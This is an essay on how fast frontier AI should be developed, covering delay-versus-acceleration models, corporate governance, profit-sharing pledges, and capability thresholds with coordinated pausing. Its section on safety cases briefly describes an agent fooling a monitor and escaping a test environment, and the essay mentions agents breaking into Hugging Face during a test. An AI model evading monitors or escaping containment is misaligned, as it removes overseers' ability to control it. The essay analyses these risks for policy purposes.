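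Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that the technology will cause one. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and that any such disaster would arrive at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, they should lower the chance to 27%, and after twenty years to 12%. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

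Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when a technology improves faster, its adoption should eventually be slower. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when future gains are very large, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. The abstract of the published *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In the model, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Regulators could tax adoption sector by sector or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

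The case for delay depends on being able to learn about harms by waiting. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that if regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially when it is reversible. Both arguments can be right about different harms. Schools can try an AI tutor and stop using it if pupils learn less, but an engineered pandemic would do too much damage for governments to learn about the risk that way.

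In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, but slower release is still useful because only use does harm. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, say slower release can also give defenders a head start. They point to the US government's 30-day early access programme, which lets defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers get a new model.

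But slower release doesn't reduce dangers that arise before release, and it may concentrate power, because it widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. Fist and Khan warn that if research speeds up, this gap could become large, giving the company a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

### The risk of standing still

Delaying advanced AI can be dangerous because AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and people would be exposed to those risks for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all the others. If the other risks total 0.1% a year and a successful AI would remove them, a one-year delay that cuts AI risk from 10% to 8% lowers total risk, but one that cuts it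 by only 0.05 percentage points raises total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued more broadly that faster growth can reduce existential risk. Technological progress can produce solutions to existing dangers, and it makes people richer. Richer people gain less from an extra dollar of consumption, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise for a time and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. They found that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may be high.

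The argument for faster progress is strongest for state risk, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. If a dangerous period lasts a century and the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 4.9%.

Transition risk comes from the advances themselves. The paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) says that running the same dangerous experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, but that faster growth increases it if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace. Suppose a set of experiments takes ten years, with a 1% risk each year. If doing them twice as fast quadruples the annual risk, the total risk rises from about 10% over ten years to about 18% over five.

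Advocates of pacing worry about exactly this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version also limited its claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, meaning faster progress across technology as a whole, so it gives much weaker support for speeding up AI alone.

### The case for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom's summary of their position, they think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

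If they are right about the danger, delay easily passes the test. Even Bostrom's calculation for people alive today favours never launching when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Someone who rejects their estimate can still support a long halt by giving weight to future generations. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a century's delay would use up 0.01% of that time, so to be worthwhile it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if future generations count.

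In Jones's model, however, giving future people more weight can justify either more caution or less. When AI was assumed to bring unlimited consumption without lengthening lives, the added weight lowered the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI was assumed to halve the death rate as well, the added weight raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

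A halt could also end with a sudden jump in capability. If companies stopped training for three years while the computing power available for a large training run quadrupled every year, they could resume with 64 times as much. Better algorithms could add to the jump. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.5. Three years at that rate would have the effect of another 43-fold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal addresses this problem by restricting infrastructure and algorithms as well as training. A 90-day delay would cause a much smaller jump, since the available computing power would grow by about 40% in that time if it quadrupled every year.

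Wider restrictions need stronger enforcement. Bostrom warns that a global prohibition could become permanent or require a system of control that drifts towards totalitarianism. Weak enforcement could leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He worries less about a leading company delaying on its own, because the delay ends when a rival catches up. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a delay of a few months would achieve very little.

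### The case for acceleration

For someone with a terminal illness, a treatment that arrives two years late may be useless. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure was found. He supports pacing even though he believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Poor people may also have more to gain. Jones's model implies that people with low consumption would be more willing to accept a risk of death in return for a much higher standard of living. Bostrom thinks giving priority to sick, old or poor people would shorten the best delay. A single pace cannot suit everyone, because young and healthy people can wait longer and have more years to lose.

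This argument is persuasive only if the benefits reach the people on whose behalf advocates demand speed. Faster frontier research may help poor patients less than wider use of existing tools would. A catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to the risk. The case for acceleration is much stronger for medical uses of existing AI than for AI systems that design their successors.

Rivalry between countries can make delay riskier. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that an American delay would let someone else win. In the example at the start, a year's delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Suppose the delay also created some chance that a less careful country would take the lead, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that chance were above about 9%, the average risk would exceed the break-even level of 9.1%, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

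Rivalry is therefore mainly a reason for one country not to delay for longer than its lead, and a much weaker reason to oppose a delay that every leading country observes.

### The case for conditional pacing

Amodei thinks developers could now make good use of more time. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

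He did not estimate how far the risk would fall. If it fell from 10% to 8% in a year, the delay would pass the test above, but a fall to 9.5% would not. Extra time also helps less if developers keep most of their staff and chips on building more capable models. A fixed delay cannot guarantee that they shift these resources, but a condition can at least prevent them from going further until they have fixed known faults or improved their safeguards.

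Fist and Khan make a more limited case for pacing and do not call for a slowdown now. They conclude that, despite substantial uncertainty, the United States should take "low-regret policy actions now" to prepare for a future in which automated AI research might require some form of pacing. By low-regret they mean policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small.

Part of their reason is how quickly AI is taking over research. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But Fist and Khan also note that Epoch AI's independent measure of capabilities showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Shortages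 of computing power or data could keep progress at its current rate even as AI does more of the research.

If pacing becomes necessary, they propose that it consist of two parts:

- Analysts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds based on rigorous analysis.
- Incentives would move talent and computing power away from those activities. The resources would go towards spreading useful AI through the economy and towards research that makes further automation safer.

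Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Resources could instead go to safety research that improves methods for controlling AI models, to using AI to repair flaws in widely used software, and to applied tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Redirecting resources this way would reduce what is lost through delay as well as the risk, so a smaller improvement in safety would justify the limit.

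They also worry that a frightening acceleration could lead unprepared governments to pass badly designed or draconian laws. Their example is a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from being used for other purposes.

Fist and Khan set seven goals for the US government:

- Make automated AI research more transparent.
- Improve the state's ability to understand it and respond.
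- Develop a strategy for managing its risks that speeds up defensive and commercial uses.
- Speed up the development of technology for verification.
- Invest in society's resilience to AI.
- Extend the American lead to gain time for managing the risks.
- Create options for international cooperation.

A reader objected that extending the United States' lead could mean accelerating the same research that pacing is supposed to restrain. The goal is consistent with the others if the United States extends its lead by making it harder for rivals to catch up. But if American companies extend it by automating their own research faster, they could reach the dangerous thresholds sooner and have less time to prepare.

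## Shared objectives and who sets them

The pace of AI development depends partly on what developers are trying to build. A company that wants tools for finding drugs or repairing software can make much progress with models that people understand and supervise, but one that wants a system far more intelligent than any person has reason to automate its own research and build that system first. If the leading companies and governments agreed that they did not want such a system, or did not want it yet, they would have less reason to hurry. They could carry out this agreement through a ceiling on capability, a company's constitution, research budgets or a promise to share profits.

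### A ceiling on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future. Altman and Brockman think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

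Unlike a waiting period, a ceiling makes winning the race less valuable. If nobody may build a system far beyond human ability, a company cannot use a short lead to build one first, though it can still compete on price, reliability and usefulness. Altman does not expect the ceiling to matter immediately. In his post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

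The phrase "relative to people" is the hardest part to pin down. The comparison could be with a typical adult, the best expert in each field or a large organisation whose members work together. Limiting one model's intelligence might achieve little if a company could run a million copies of the model. A score for predicting text, such as perplexity, which OpenAI prefers, does not resolve either problem.

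Altman and Brockman would let the ceiling rise as human capabilities grow. If people who use AI count as more capable, each new model would raise the ceiling for the next one. To avoid this, developers would have to measure people's capabilities without AI tools.

The ceiling would bind only the companies that accept it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The proposal also concerns only one objective, human control, and leaves open which humans would have that control. A system that obeys its owner perfectly could still help that owner take power from everyone else.

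### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Company law can bind a developer to a purpose before a difficult decision arises. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Twitter's directors could not easily have refused such a high offer just because they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern.

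The law does much more to protect directors who choose safety than to make them choose it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike. To sue, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so a stock-market listing would make a suit far easier to bring. But courts give directors wide discretion, and few investors are likely to sue for slower releases. People harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit unless they own enough shares.

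Anthropic recognised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit status lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company therefore created a trust with a single share, which lets the five trustees choose directors but gives them no financial stake.

The trust survived Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, but its control of the board is less secure than a simple count suggests. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. The Associated Press account carried by Boston 25 News is more exact:

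- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Other shareholders elect three, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to the appointment or removal.

In a dispute with the founders, then, the trust can count on three board seats. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, and would have to work through the directors. The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might unite against the trustees in a disagreement over whether to hold back a model for extra tests.

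Founders and employees now have a great deal of money at stake. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision hurts profits. Amodei responded to such concerns on the day of the listing by promising to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". The company warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

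Anthropic's earlier restraint is some evidence that the arrangement can work. In April 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. In June it released a similar model with safeguards and kept the original restricted. But Gadinis noted that the founders and trustees agreed about Mythos, and that the company thought it was ahead at the time. There has been no public case in which the trustees wanted a costly delay and the founders did not.

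### OpenAI's foundation and its promise to assist a rival

A non-profit foundation formally controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation under 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release. State officials can enforce the agreements' conditions, which gives the public a representative that Anthropic's trust lacks. However, the foundation and the company have almost the same board members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, found that only two of the foundation's eleven directors were not also on the company's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. OpenAI has filed preliminary papers for a listing of its own, but Altman said that month that the company had delayed it.

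In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

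The promise was still in OpenAI's Charter in April 2026, when *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. But OpenAI published new principles that month, and *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) noted that they did not repeat the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) expected only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other developers on serious problems before going further. Under the older promise, OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

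OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a related difficulty, because Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to reports that Willison collected, the companies defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion for early investors, and in October 2025 they assigned an expert panel to verify any claim to have reached it. Their April 2026 agreement apparently ended the clause. Two companies with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake did not find a lasting way to make contract terms depend on AGI, so a one-paragraph promise to an unnamed rival is unlikely to be firmer.

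### Directing research towards safety and defence

Even developers who refuse a ceiling might agree to put more effort into some technologies than others. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose an AI system that breaks into computers arrives in January, and a system that repairs the weaknesses it exploits arrives in July. Attackers then have a six-month advantage. If developers delay the first system by three months and finish the second three months early, both arrive in April and the advantage disappears.

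Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of technology: those that make a risky invention safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less dangerous. Funders can ask which of these they could speed up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the approach a more optimistic form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", which can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wanted faster progress in areas such as vaccines, secure software and tools for judging information, because these protect people without giving one authority control over everyone. In a January 2025 follow-up, he also suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if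 a warning sign appeared.

Acemoglu argues for redirecting innovation by changing what companies find profitable. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at only about 5% after recent reforms. A company might therefore replace a worker with a machine that was no more productive. He would like governments to remove this tax advantage and support AI that makes workers better at their jobs. In earlier work on clean energy, he and colleagues found that a temporary subsidy could sometimes change the direction of research permanently, because further improvements to a technology become easier and more profitable once enough researchers have worked on it.

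These policies rely on financial pressure. A public funder can refuse to pay for a dangerous project, and a tax changes what is profitable for every company. But much frontier research is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and a model learns from their choices, partly to align AI with human wishes. It also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the current commercial race. Similarly, attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws in software.

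A joint public laboratory would give governments more control over AI development. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN's members share its costs, and the laboratory does no military work and makes its results public. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that major governments might set up a project that many existing efforts could join, or agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capabilities.

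A joint laboratory would slow a race only if the competitors moved their most advanced work into it. Otherwise it would be one more competitor. CERN had an easier task, because particle physics offers little immediate profit and CERN's members could publish nearly everything. A joint AI laboratory could not publish the weights of a dangerous model without defeating its purpose. Cost is another obstacle. CERN spends less than 2 billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion in its listing. A smaller laboratory that worked only on alignment, evaluation and defence would be more realistic, because it would need fewer chips and companies would have less reason to keep its results secret.

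### Sharing the gains

Part of the fear of losing the race is a fear of being left with nothing. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a remedy in which companies promise to give away a rising share of their profits if AI makes those profits extraordinarily large. The promise costs each company little if made before anyone knows who will win, because most of them will probably never have to pay.

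If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, a clause might take nothing from the first $100 billion of a company's annual profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything higher. A company with $2 trillion in profit would pay $209 billion, which could go to people in every country.

If people expect a share of a rival's success, they have less reason to take risks to prevent it. In the race model, this lowers enmity. The effect is weaker for companies, because the money goes to the public and a losing company's investors receive little of it. The effect could be stronger for governments, if they trusted a foreign company to pay their citizens. But money cannot make up for military weakness or the loss of political power, which are much of what governments fear.

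A signed clause would be a contract, but the company could move profits to a subsidiary, spend them on more chips or try to renegotiate. OpenAI has already changed one arrangement of this kind. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company.

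Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $50 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. Its founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to more than $112 billion based on the value of their holdings after the listing. These gifts would be enormous, but the donors choose who benefits, and the percentages do not rise if Anthropic comes to dominate the economy.

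### Who may decide

Company leaders designed most of these commitments, although the consequences would also affect people who never dealt with their companies. Responsible innovation offers a procedure for involving others. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its four parts in 2013: innovators should think ahead about possible effects (anticipation), question their own aims and assumptions (reflection), bring in the public and people affected (inclusion), and change course in response to what they learn (responsiveness).

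"Developing a framework for responsible innovation" applies its framework to a British geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day help cool the planet. The funders made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel. The panel wanted more work on public engagement and on the technology's wider effects, so the funders postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it in 2012, partly because a patent application had raised a conflict of interest. The panel had influence because the funders could withhold money, and nobody has that leverage over an AI company that pays for its own research.

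Another difficulty with asking the public early is the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult. A citizens' panel in 2018 could hardly have discussed agents that break out of a test, and by 2030 a panel may find that hospitals and armies cannot work without such agents. Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible so that people could correct mistakes when they discovered them.

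Rapid progress leaves less time between discovering a problem with a technology and depending on it. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI research tool drafted and Andrew Maynard edited, argued that responsible innovation assumes people have time to think and are open to sharing. Pacing development could provide the time, but it would not make companies share their plans with outsiders. In September, InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but OpenAI's policy chief gave no details about it.

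Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting company leaders set the terms at all. He accepted that Amodei was probably sincere, but thought that each of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they became inconvenient. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and had not been worried enough to postpone its listing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing AI company Cohere, similarly complained that safety rules written by the leading companies could protect their lead.

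Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection, because regulators would have the power to block a release or a training run even if Anthropic disagreed. But a company can still gain from laws that require what it already does. That self-interest is a reason to have people with no stake in the outcome write the rules, though it does not prove the rules wrong, since a careful company would favour careful rules anyway.

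Altman's *Our principles* accepts that AI laboratories alone should not make the key decisions, but experiments in public deliberation have been much more modest. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try other methods. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reported that Brockman was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration. These projects showed that strangers can agree on many rules for a chatbot. However, the participants did not decide whether or when a company should train its next model, and the companies could ignore their advice.

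In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Yet 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said superintelligence should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, so Gallup's result is better evidence, but in both surveys most respondents put safety ahead of speed.

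The polls show that Americans had little enthusiasm for developing AI as fast as possible even before the incidents of 2026, but not how long they would wait for a cure, or whether they would still wait if China did not wait. People in other countries would also live with the results, and an American majority cannot consent on their behalf.

### Whether rivals can agree on objectives

Companies, states and publics want different things from AI. Trump and Sacks want the United States to stay ahead of China. Altman wants to put powerful AI in as many hands as possible, while Amodei worries about authoritarian states getting it first. Some people would accept a gradual handover of control to AI, which Altman and Brockman strongly rejected, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. No procedure is likely to turn these aims into a common vision of a good future.

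Supporters of coordination can reply that it doesn't require a shared objective. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. A general who wants reliable weapons, an investor who fears lawsuits and a parent who fears extinction could all oppose releasing a system that nobody can control. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI said that developers should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". A government could agree with that rule without sharing any of OpenAI's hopes for what comes afterwards.

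This reply is persuasive for outcomes that would harm everyone, such as losing control of a highly capable system. It is much weaker for concentrated power or mass unemployment, since some companies and governments might expect to benefit from them. Even parties that all want to avoid the same disaster may accept different levels of risk. If one would stop at a 1% risk, another at 5% and a third at 20%, the least cautious party sets the limit at 20% unless the others can offer it something in return for stopping sooner.

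Companies may also disagree about how large the risk is. Two companies could promise to stop at a 5% risk, then estimate 2% and 10% for the same model. To act together, they would need to replace "safe enough" with a test that both accept before either knows the result.

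## Capability thresholds that decide when development must wait

A capability threshold lets developers decide in advance when they will stop. A wait at a threshold ends when the safety work is done, rather than after a fixed period, and a developer whose safeguards are already in place does not have to wait.

A threshold for hacking might work like this:

1. Developers choose a measure, such as how many of 100 practice networks a model can break into without help.
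2. They set a level, say 40 networks.
3. They test each new model during training and again before anyone uses it.
4. If a model reaches 40, its developer must show that its safeguards would prevent attacks on real networks.
5. If the evidence is good enough, work continues towards the next threshold. If not, the developer stops whatever activities the agreement covers until it has better evidence.

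### The measure and the level

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the simplest measure because a developer knows it before training starts. But it measures only what goes into a model, and better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. One estimate equates a year of algorithmic progress with a 3.5-fold increase in compute. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the compute limit using about a twelfth as much compute.

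Perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers, reflects the result of training and is not tied to any particular danger. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but they cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

The level is just as hard to choose. Alaga and Schuett thought it should be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss a dangerous model. They did not settle how to balance the two. Developers also need a safety margin because they test only at intervals. Suppose the danger begins at 50 networks and scores rise by 10 between tests. A developer that stops only at 50 could measure a harmless 49 in one test and a dangerous 59 in the next. With a threshold of 40, it would stop before reaching 50.

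A threshold also determines who is exempt from the rules. In 2023 OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

### Evidence that the safeguards are enough

A developer can use its evidence to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The developer has to show why the system is safe, and a lack of proof that it is dangerous is not enough.

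*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments an AI developer could make that a model is safe, including that it is unable to cause a disaster, that controls would stop it if it tried, and that it can be trusted not to try. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, and a well-placed capability threshold marks the point where that argument no longer holds and the developer has to rely on controls or trust.

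Suppose a monitor misses one in every 100 attempts by an agent to attack an outside network, and the test environment blocks nine in ten attempts. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But an agent clever enough to fool the monitor may also be good at escaping the test environment. If the environment blocks none of the attempts that the monitor misses, one in 100 succeeds, ten times as many.

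Reviewers therefore need to attack a safety case's assumptions as well as check its figures. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that frontier developers agree on how to evaluate highly capable new models and how to attack the safety cases for them. He wanted these norms in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

### Thresholds that one company sets for itself

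Developers already publish safety frameworks that tie capability thresholds to required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

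Capability can rise gradually between two levels while the required safeguards stay the same. *ryan greenblatt's shortform* raised this problem with Anthropic's framework, which at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It argued that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for even the models just below the ASL-4 threshold. A model that can do more than automate an entry-level researcher's work could greatly speed up AI research for whoever stole it.

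OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a sensible precaution for a company acting alone, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone's thresholds.

A shared threshold removes much of this pressure. Suppose one company reaches the threshold in January and needs five months to prepare its safeguards, and its rival will reach it in April. If only the first company has to wait, its rival overtakes it in April. If both have to wait, the rival must also stop in April, and can resume before the first company only if it finishes its safeguards sooner. The leader still loses most or all of its three-month lead, so companies that are behind have more reason than the leader to accept a shared threshold.

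### Coordinated Pausing

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* explains how one company's test result could bind the others. In their scheme, a model "fails" a test when it shows a sufficiently dangerous ability. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it.
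3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls, such as limits on who can use it.
5. Developers resume work when they have reached a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Participants could not publish the weights of their frontier models, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

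How far a pause extends depends on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggested comparing their design, size, training data or compute, but left the definition to later research. Under a narrow definition, a rival with a slightly different design can carry on towards the same danger, while a broad one means one company's mistake can stop the whole industry.

They also suggested that the test for resuming work should be harder than the test that triggered the pause. Otherwise a developer could retrain its model until it barely passed the original test, without making it safer in any other situation.

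The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Developers can choose tests that their models will pass, and one company that refuses to join could cause severe harm |
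| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | The agreement may break competition law, and a developer can pay the penalty and continue |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one organisation with so much power, and the tests themselves can be dangerous |
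| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, and regulators may not enforce them |

The penalty for breaking a pausing agreement would have to be very large. If a company expected to earn an extra $2 billion by finishing a model two months early, a $500 million penalty would not stop it. Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue.

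They considered voluntary pausing the easiest version to introduce but the least desirable. They found the mutual auditor particularly promising in the near term and thought that the law should eventually require pauses. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could warn other developers without the companies talking to each other. But its decisions could cost developers billions of dollars, so they might accept it only if the tests left little room for opinion and their main rivals also joined.

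Companies could also abuse a shared trigger. A developer that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and one that was ahead might report a false alarm to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett proposed transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams.

Testers can create danger too, because they deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compared some of these tests to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study it. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

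A developer might also release a different model from the one the auditor tested. According to its documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI released a different version from the one outsiders had tested. An auditor could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but developers often update models after release, and each important update would need another test.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for the principle, but most of the difficulty lies in agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

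### Pachocki's case for perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for common safety standards before he proposed a way to measure progress towards them. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In his November essay, he proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

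To calculate a model's perplexity, engineers have it read text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)].

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is that average before the exponential is taken. Engineers also call it the loss.

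Pachocki argued that pretraining creates most of a model's underlying abilities and that later training mainly brings them out. He matched OpenAI's scores to the abilities that appeared:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of reasoning written out step by step |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
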